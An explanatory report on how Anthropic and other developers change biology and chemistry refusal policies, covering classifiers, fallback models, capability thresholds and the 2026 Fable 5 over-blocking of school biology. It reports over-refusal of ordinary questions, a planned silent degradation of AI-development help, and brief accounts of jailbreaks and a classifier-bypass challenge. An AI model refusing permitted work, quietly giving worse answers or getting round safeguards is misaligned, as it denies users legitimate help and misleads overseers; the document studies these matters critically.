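# How AI developers change their refusal policies in biology and chemistry, and what they publish about it

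## What an AI refusal policy consists of

An AI refusal policy is the set of rules and systems that decide which requests an AI model declines, answers in part or hands to another model. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have refusal policies for many subjects, from self-harm to computer hacking. Biology and chemistry are among the hardest subjects to write policies for, because much of what a student or a drug company needs to know could also help someone make a weapon. Developers risk helping that person if they block too little, and withholding ordinary science and medicine from everyone else if they block too much.

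A refusal policy consists of text that the developer publishes, behaviour that the developer trains into the model, and software that runs alongside the model and that the developer can replace quickly. The best-documented example is the policy for Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. In early July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 was declining school-level biology questions, including how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

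### The path of one question

The outermost layer of a refusal policy is the usage policy, the published terms on what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to the company's products, including people who use another firm's app built on Claude. It prohibits developing or deploying biological and chemical weapons, and altering biological or chemical agents to make them more harmful. Both prohibitions concern what a person is trying to do, so asking an ordinary biology question doesn't violate them. The policy gives Anthropic grounds to act against a customer, but it cannot block a request by itself.

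A separate kind of document sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". One of the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that the company's models should never facilitate the creation of biological weapons. Anthropic publishes a comparable document for Claude, called a constitution.

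Developers train models to follow such rules. They show the model examples of harmful prompts paired with refusals, then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well against the rules more likely. The trained model tends to follow the rules, but this is not guaranteed. It can misjudge an innocent question, and a user can sometimes get round the training with a carefully worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. When the model itself declines, the user typically sees an ordinary reply explaining that it will not help.

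Safety classifiers seem to have blocked the caterpillar question. These are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic trains them on examples it writes from a rulebook. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this rulebook the classifier's constitution, which is a different text from the constitution that governs Claude. The notice that users saw in July suggests that a classifier was responsible, because it said that Fable's safeguards had flagged the message and that they "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work", as NDTV Profit reported.

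A classifier can stop an answer before the model starts writing it or partway through. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, says software developers should discard the partial answer in the second case. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, as well as what the user typed. A pupil who asks about caterpillars and attaches a textbook chapter on viruses could therefore lose the answer because of the chapter.

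In an arrangement called fallback, the system passes a blocked question to a less capable model, whose help would be less useful to someone with bad intentions. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, then an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the same block because the original question is still part of the conversation. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model by hand. Opus has its own safeguards, so it could also block the question.

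When people use Claude through another company's software, Anthropic does not switch models automatically. The company must set up fallback to another model itself. Until it does, a question blocked at the outset returns an empty answer with a machine-readable reason, such as "bio", and what the user sees depends on how the company built its software. Anthropic says in a guide for developers that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are both labelled "refusal", but the attached category identifies the classifier responsible.

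Account enforcement applies to the person making the requests. If Anthropic suspects a violation of its usage policy, it may warn the user, slow or limit the account, or suspend or terminate access. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company removes users who consistently attempt jailbreaks. A user whose harmless question is blocked is unlikely to be penalized, since the usage policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Anthropic's help page recommends rewording a blocked question, but the usage policy forbids intentionally bypassing the safeguards.

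Developers vet some users and give them access with fewer refusals in their field. In 2025, Anthropic described manually checking the legitimacy of a user's organisation and its information security before exempting the user from certain classifiers. Exempted users may be using the same model as the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

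### Errors, margins and dual use

A classifier that sorts requests into harmless and harmful can mislabel either kind, and developers sometimes deliberately accept one error to avoid the other. Five terms recur in their explanations.

| Term | Meaning | Example from biology | Example from chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A harmless request that the safeguards block | A child asks how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly | A householder asks why a label warns against mixing two cleaning products |
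| False negative | A harmful request that the safeguards let through | Someone disguises a request for help with a dangerous germ as homework | Someone disguises a request for help with a poison as a pest-control question |
| Over-refusal | A pattern of blocking harmless requests | A class finds that most of its revision questions fail | A swimming-pool firm finds that its questions about chlorine fail week after week |
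| Safety margin | Requests that are very probably harmless but that the developer blocks on purpose, because they lie close to dangerous ones | A patient asks how a virus in the news enters cells | A gardener asks how an insecticide affects an insect's nerves |
| Dual-use | Useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm | Growing a pathogen in order to make a live vaccine against it | Isolating toxic components of snake venom, which led to the blood-pressure drug captopril |

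Anthropic, which supplied the vaccine and captopril examples, pictures all biology requests along a line. The line runs from clearly benign requests on the left, through the safety margin and then dual-use requests, to clearly harmful ones on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary on this line. Moving the boundary left blocks more disguised harmful requests but also more benign ones, such as those about caterpillars, and moving it right blocks fewer of both. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes neighbouring requests.

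A developer might knowingly block a request that is very probably harmless because answering a harmful one could do much more damage than blocking a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *C* the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* is a million times *C*, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. Fallback lowers *C* because the user still gets some answer, so a wide safety margin does less harm. The calculation is weak because nobody can measure *p* or *H* precisely for a catastrophe that has not happened. Anthropic made the same argument informally. It expected to frustrate legitimate users and accepted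 that because misuse could be catastrophic.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and for Fable 5 that scope includes dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. When the classifier blocks a legitimate vaccine researcher for such work, it is working as Anthropic intended, and the block is not a false positive even if the research is harmless. Blocks within the safety margin do count as false positives. As of September 2026, Anthropic lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, and on the same page advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. The two statements are compatible under Anthropic's definition, but a biologist who read only the first would overestimate how often the model will help.

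### Four kinds of change

A developer can change the outcome of a request by revising the written rule, the classifier that applies it, the group of users the rule covers, or what happens after a request is blocked.

Edits to the written rule are the easiest to trace. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revision on 15 August 2025 that took effect on 15 September. The company also keeps an archive of superseded versions, where its *Usage Policy* (2024) is marked as replaced and shows an effective date of 6 June 2024. ConductAtlas, an outside service that tracks such terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

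Changes to a classifier can affect users just as much. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rulebook for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which then let through many harmless questions it had blocked since launch. Anthropic mentioned no change to its usage policy in the announcement, and it didn't need to make one, because a ban on biological weapons is compatible with both a broad and a narrow classifier.

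A developer can change which group a policy covers without changing how it treats the general public. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had set up an access programme for advanced biology and expected to open enrolment soon. By November life scientists could apply. A policy can also differ by sales channel. The August classifier reached Claude's own apps and developer platform first and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services later, so for a time the answer to a biology question could depend on where the customer had bought access.

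Since Fable 5's launch, Anthropic has repeatedly changed what happens after a request is blocked. Blocked biology questions now go to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. In the June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the simplest setup required developers to name a fallback model; by November they could let Anthropic choose. Billing seems to have changed too. A June guide on longform.social, a second-hand source, reported no charge for requests blocked before any output, but Anthropic now charges for them when the biology classifier is responsible, to deter large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards.

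In the clearest case of this kind, which is outside biology, Anthropic planned at Fable 5's launch to limit the model's help with some AI-development work without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected on his blog to a model that would silently give worse replies, and soon reported that Anthropic had backed down after widespread anger among researchers. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among those that switch to another model, and the user can see the switch.

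A developer can change its classifiers, coverage and handling of blocks without editing its usage policy, because the policy does not fix any of them. The policy addresses customers and their purposes, and where it mentions safeguards, it leaves the company discretion. Anthropic states that real-time safeguards "may block or limit certain outputs" and that it may offer adjusted safeguards to approved applicants. The safeguards run on the company's servers, so a new version takes effect without the customer installing or accepting anything. Anthropic does not publish its default fallback routing for each model, and it warns that the categories for which it bills blocked requests may change. Someone who monitored only the usage policy would have missed the August change to the biology classifier.

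### Criteria, timelines and notices

Developers' statements about future changes mix criteria and timelines. A criterion is the condition under which a developer will make a change, and a timeline is the date or period in which it will make or reconsider the change. Before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic gave a criterion when it said it would release models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It did not include a measurement and a threshold that would let an outsider check whether the company had met this criterion.

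In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would include the model through 22 June and that it would be removed on 23 June. About the biology and chemistry blocks, it wrote only that it hoped to narrow them "as soon as possible" and that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks". Part of this difference is reasonable, because a company controls its own price list but cannot know in advance how long it will take to build a more accurate classifier. Anthropic could still have named a date for reviewing the blocks, since a review date would not have committed it to loosening them.

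A notice after the fact records a change the developer has already made. For example, the biology entry on Anthropic's help page includes the line "Classifier updated: August 6, 2026", and the fuller explanation appeared on 7 August. A user whose question failed on 5 August could learn from the dated line that it was worth asking again, but not what had prompted the change or when Anthropic would next revisit the classifier.

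## How evidence of dangerous capability leads to stricter refusals

Developers usually tighten refusals in biology and chemistry when tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a weapon. They set out the reasoning in a safety framework, a published document that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic describes the original commitments in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

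People at each company still have to decide which tests to run, whether the results cross a threshold, and which requests to block. Developers publish a good deal about the tests, less about how they weigh the results, and only a broad outline of the topics they block.

### From test results to a judgement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, describes the testing in detail. Anthropic ran many of the tests on a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. In expert red teaming, specialists probed the model for dangerous help and compared the model with sources and experts of differing quality. In uplift trials, the company measured how much better people performed with the model's help. It also ran automated tests on several versions of the model and reported the highest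 score for each test.

The results were mixed. The model was good at combining published research, but the specialists found that it over-complicated experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In one trial, none of the biology PhD graduates who tried to construct a catastrophic scenario produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. On a separate task, designing genetic sequences, the model was the first to nearly match leading experts. Anthropic concluded that the model had not yet reached the company's capability threshold for novel weapons.

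Anthropic gives no rule for weighing success at sequence design against failure at planning, so a reader can follow this reasoning but not reproduce it. The company acknowledged that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective evidence. The model scored so highly on many of the objectively marked tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on red teaming by two experts.

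Anthropic makes the final decision itself. Its specialists write up their findings, colleagues criticise them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decides how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models. The chief executive and the officer both approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the board's approval for a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

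### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, called CB-1 in its system cards, and another for novel weapons, called CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has levels named High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a Critical Capability Level, with a lower alert threshold as an early warning. The table gives shortened wording from Anthropic as of July 2026, OpenAI as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind as of September 2025.

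| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain ASL-3 protections: classifiers, exemptions for trusted users only, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model |
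| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel weapons with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond what tools from 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
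| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | Have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | Score highly enough on early-warning tests that it may be nearing the critical level | Assess the model further and prepare a response |
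| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Give people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold cover nearly the same danger, a novice making a known weapon, but OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with those of 2023. Google DeepMind includes people with medium resources at its first critical level, so it does not draw the same line between novices and well-equipped teams. None of the three developers' thresholds list the questions a model should refuse. Anthropic says that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

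Thresholds can also change between models. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, with weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The revised threshold requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

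Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording it had just removed.

Anthropic had said in April that a very literal reading of the old threshold would already cover many existing models, and that it would probably revise the text. The revision also made one part of the test easier to meet, by lowering the level of damage required. Both points are reasons to doubt that Anthropic changed the threshold to keep its new model below it, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one. Anyone comparing two of Anthropic's CB-2 judgements needs to check which wording was in force for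 each.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the threshold for these safeguards at the time as the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company applied the safeguards if a model had crossed this threshold or if the company had not ruled that out.

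Much of the evidence came from written exercises. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the Claude group's plans much higher and found far fewer critical failures in them, especially when participants had used Opus 4. On a separate test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year.

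Anthropic had much less evidence from real laboratories. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, so the pilot could not show much either way.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the Opus 4 decision to TIME. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but the company felt the model was close enough that it could not rule out the risk.

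OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It switched on the safeguards for that level, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring conversations for biological content.

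The criteria "cannot rule out" and "has shown" place the burden of proof on opposite sides. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, it would add extra safeguards under a policy of acting whenever it cannot rule danger out, but not under a policy of waiting until danger has been shown. Under the "cannot rule out" criterion, a developer can tighten safeguards without any new proof of danger, because its model has become too capable for the tests that used to show it was safe. Loosening them again is hard because the developer must show that the model lacks an ability.

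Anthropic seems to have moved away from this criterion for its higher threshold. From October 2024, its framework required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Since rewriting the framework in February 2026, the company has focused less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging the overall level of risk. In June 2026, it called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In 2025, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because of a similar degree of doubt about the novice threshold.

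A developer must also judge whether its safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not set a meaningful numerical target for this and aimed instead to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work each. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and the company warned that they might be easier to defeat.

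### Why Anthropic blocked most biology in June 2026

Anthropic deliberately kept its 2025 safeguards narrow. Kaplan said at the time that the company was trying to target "the most pernicious" misuses and not every biological weapon. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it kept the existing weapons classifiers and added new ones that detected the topics of biology and chemistry.

Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting the narrow blocks: it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek its models' help with highly risky biological research, and it believed that models had become better at real scientific tasks. The first matters because a skilled team may want help with work that looks like ordinary advanced biology, which a classifier that flags only obvious weapons questions would let through.

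Anthropic illustrated the second reason with a test on adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the virus variants but not published them, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for the task, yet they outperformed sophisticated AI systems built specifically for work on proteins.

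Anthropic's point was that this skill is dual-use. The result is good evidence that the model could do a useful step in gene therapy research, but weaker evidence that it could help make a weapon. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a person designing a dangerous virus would have to get many harder things right.

Neither reason explains why the blocks extended to topics such as caterpillars. Anthropic said the blocks were broad because it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". With more time before the launch, it might have built a classifier that separated advanced virology from school biology. The company reported that all of Fable 5's classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a poor measure of how often they affected biologists,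 since most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

The June blocks also resemble the safeguards that Anthropic prescribes for CB-2, which are protections of ASL-3 strength over an "expanded set of potential use cases". Anthropic applied the blocks even though it had judged that the model did not reach CB-2. It therefore made its biggest tightening in biology to date without announcing that a model had crossed a new threshold.

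Safeguards can differ between releases, as Claude Opus 5 shows. Anthropic released this model, part of its cheaper Opus line, in July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, considered it weaker in offensive hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. That made it a natural choice for answering the biology questions that Fable 5 was not allowed to answer.

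Opus 5.5 followed in September with stricter safeguards than Opus 5. The case for lighter safeguards on Opus 5 rested on its lack of certain abilities, so if-then reasoning would lead to stricter ones if Opus 5.5 had regained some of those abilities. A laboratory that had chosen Opus 5 because it was more permissive in biology could not count on the same from the upgrade.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

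In September 2026 Anthropic had to make the CB-2 judgement again for Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

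Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but they criticised Anthropic for basing that conclusion heavily on the subjective opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, of whom only three commented on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no new automated test for CB-2 since May. They suspected that one existing test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources of the model. A low score might therefore reflect a small computing budget more than a lack of skill.

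Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The company did report tests of the model's ability to speed up AI research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also states in the system card that external evaluators test versions of its models and that their input contributes to its decisions on risk. Readers cannot tell from this general statement whether any outsider checked the CB-2 judgement, or what they found.

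Anthropic's framework would not have required it to commission such a check. The company must obtain an external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of a Risk Report but does not have to. These rules seem poorly suited to biology, where Anthropic has a good public-safety reason to withhold details and readers therefore most need an independent reviewer to see them.

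A separate doubt is whether models that score well on tests give people real help. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a working laboratory. The participants attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

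The result is a reason not to read too much into trials that test only written plans. People who write a much better plan with an AI model's help may still fail in the laboratory, where they have to keep cells alive and notice when a procedure is going wrong. Anthropic similarly called its own planning trials imperfect proxies for real situations.

However, the trial does not show that AI help is useless. The two percentages correspond to only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a more than twofold improvement).

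The models also dated from mid-2025, a year before Fable 5. Because the participants were novices, the trial is relevant to thresholds such as CB-1 and High, but it cannot show whether a newer model would help the well-resourced teams that Anthropic cited when it widened its blocks in June 2026.

### Conditions for relaxing safeguards

Developers explain much more clearly what would make them tighten safeguards than what would let them loosen them. In its framework, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" for known weapons. Robustness means how hard the safeguards are to get around, not how many topics they cover. Anthropic could therefore keep this promise while unblocking most of biology, as long as the remaining blocks were no easier to defeat. The promise doesn't specify when Anthropic should narrow the blocks in this way.

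Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes to the practices in its Risk Reports do not significantly increase risk. This limits how far it can loosen those practices, but Anthropic again gives no condition for loosening them. In 2025 Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 could return to the more permissive ASL-2 safeguards if further testing showed it did not need the stricter ones. He did not name a test or score that would show this.

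The most explicit conditions under which developers would relax their requirements involve competitors. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic has committed to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but this commitment applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

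Neither condition helps a biologist predict when a model will answer more questions, because neither depends on the classifier's accuracy or on new evidence about the model. But Anthropic used a retrained classifier to narrow Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, and its framework does not explicitly list retraining as a reason to loosen restrictions.

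## How a developer loosens a refusal rule that is too broad

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks on 6 August 2026, 58 days after launching the model, because it believed it had trained a more accurate classifier. It had not concluded that the model was less dangerous than it first thought. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else.

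Anthropic has described how it built the new classifier and how many fewer requests the classifier blocks than the old one. It has said much less about whether the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests, which is harder to establish.

### From the launch to the July complaints

Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions when Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, but people asking about science triggered them far more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an outside test using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18%, but fell to 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards therefore seem to have blocked roughly two in five of the questions.

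By 11 June, Anthropic had said it was tuning its biology and cybersecurity classifiers "to trigger less often on harmless requests", according to a post from its developer account on X copied in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It gave no date for the change. The account asked users to report mistaken blocks through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. Anthropic was also keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives.

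In the same post, Anthropic explained why some blocks might become broader. It had agreed to make its hidden limits on AI-development work visible, and it warned that visible limits are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false positives to keep them robust. Biology has a similar problem, because an attacker can learn that a particular wording failed from the same fallback notice that lets an honest user know what happened.

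On 12 June the US government cut the public trial short with an export control directive, an order restricting what a company may supply to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

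Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

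MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company considered this too narrow a problem to justify recalling a model. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed that governments must be able to block deployments in extraordinary cases, but said this decision did not appear to follow a clear, rules-based process. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

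These accounts describe a dispute about cybersecurity, so neither the order nor its removal is evidence that the biology blocks were too broad or too narrow. But the suspension gave Anthropic less time to learn from users' complaints, because the original biology classifier was in public use for only about 39 of the 58 days before Anthropic replaced it.

Users began complaining again as soon as the model came back. NDTV Profit reported that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, posted that Fable 5 was "as useless as before" after it apparently refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Another user received a basic answer about mitochondria, along with a notice that the broad safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer its most advanced capabilities sooner.

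Some users claimed that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model after the controls ended. The biology complaints are poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had been blocking almost all biology since 9 June, and Unutmaz's complaint was that nothing had changed.

### How Anthropic revised the classifier

Anthropic says it spent several weeks on the August revision, which had five steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution and described benign uses in detail so that the classifier would let them through.
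2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. It developed new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on this data.
5. It checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, while allowing more benign requests.

Anthropic could add a rule that allows questions about blood tests, but the rule would have little effect until the company turned it into training examples. These might include questions about cholesterol marked as allowed and similar-looking questions about poisons marked as blocked.

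Expert comments matter most for the exemptions. A rule that allows clinical questions gives an attacker a reason to pose as a doctor. An infectious disease specialist might notice that a proposed exemption was too broad, and a family doctor might notice that it still excluded routine work. Anthropic did not name the experts or say what it changed in response.

Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which allowed the company to move the boundary between allowed and blocked requests. Moving the boundary would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had not improved. The check in the fifth step is therefore the main evidence that Anthropic did not weaken protection for the sake of convenience, and the company published only a general description of the check's result.

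### What stayed blocked

The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the August update "a rewrite, not a removal". Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology they were studying, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 continued to pass dual-use requests to Opus 5, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design. After the update, Fable 5 should have answered a nurse who asked what a high potassium reading meant, but a drug company's request to redesign a molecule would probably still have gone to Opus 5.

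By October, Anthropic's help page also listed drug design among the affected subjects. According to the page, the blocks covered "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, so Fable 5 presumably answered some of them. The safety margin remained but was narrower.

It is unclear whether Anthropic loosened its restrictions on ordinary chemistry. At launch, it sent most requests "related to biology and chemistry" to the fallback model. In its August announcement, Anthropic described changes to its biology safeguards but did not say whether it now blocked fewer questions about school or industrial chemistry. The October help page still named chemistry among the requests that go to Opus 5 when the safeguards block them. However, the page's list of blocked subjects included neighbouring fields such as toxicology and molecular design, but not chemistry itself.

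If one classifier covers both biology and chemistry, the retraining may also have helped a pupil asking how to balance an equation. Anthropic might equally have left the chemistry rules unchanged. To find out, a chemistry teacher would have had to try some questions before and after 6 August.

### What the reported percentages measure

Anthropic said that in its testing the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It gave another 85% figure, which describes something different, when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported a further fall in blocks.

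| Date of announcement | What fell | Reported fall | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | All biology-related fallbacks | About 85% | Fable 5 before the update |
| 1 September | Blocks of benign questions about elementary biology and medicine | 85% | Fable 5 at launch |
| 1 September | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | About 60% | Earlier safeguards on Fable 5 |
| 9 November | Biology blocks in claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork | About 40% | Fable 5.1 |

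The two 85% figures refer to the same loosening, so about 15% of the original blocks remained. Two successive 85% cuts would have left only about 2%.

The August and September figures also count different requests. The August figure includes every biology fallback, even those Anthropic intends to keep, while the September figure covers only benign questions at an elementary or medical level. If Anthropic kept blocking nearly all research requests, the total could fall by 85% only if blocks on benign questions fell by more than that. Both figures can be right if elementary and medical questions caused almost all the original fallbacks, or if the other blocks fell by a similar proportion.

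News reports can easily leave out the qualification about elementary questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. A research biologist could have expected this to include questions about laboratory work, although Anthropic had said that Fable 5.1 would still redirect life-sciences research and development to its Opus models.

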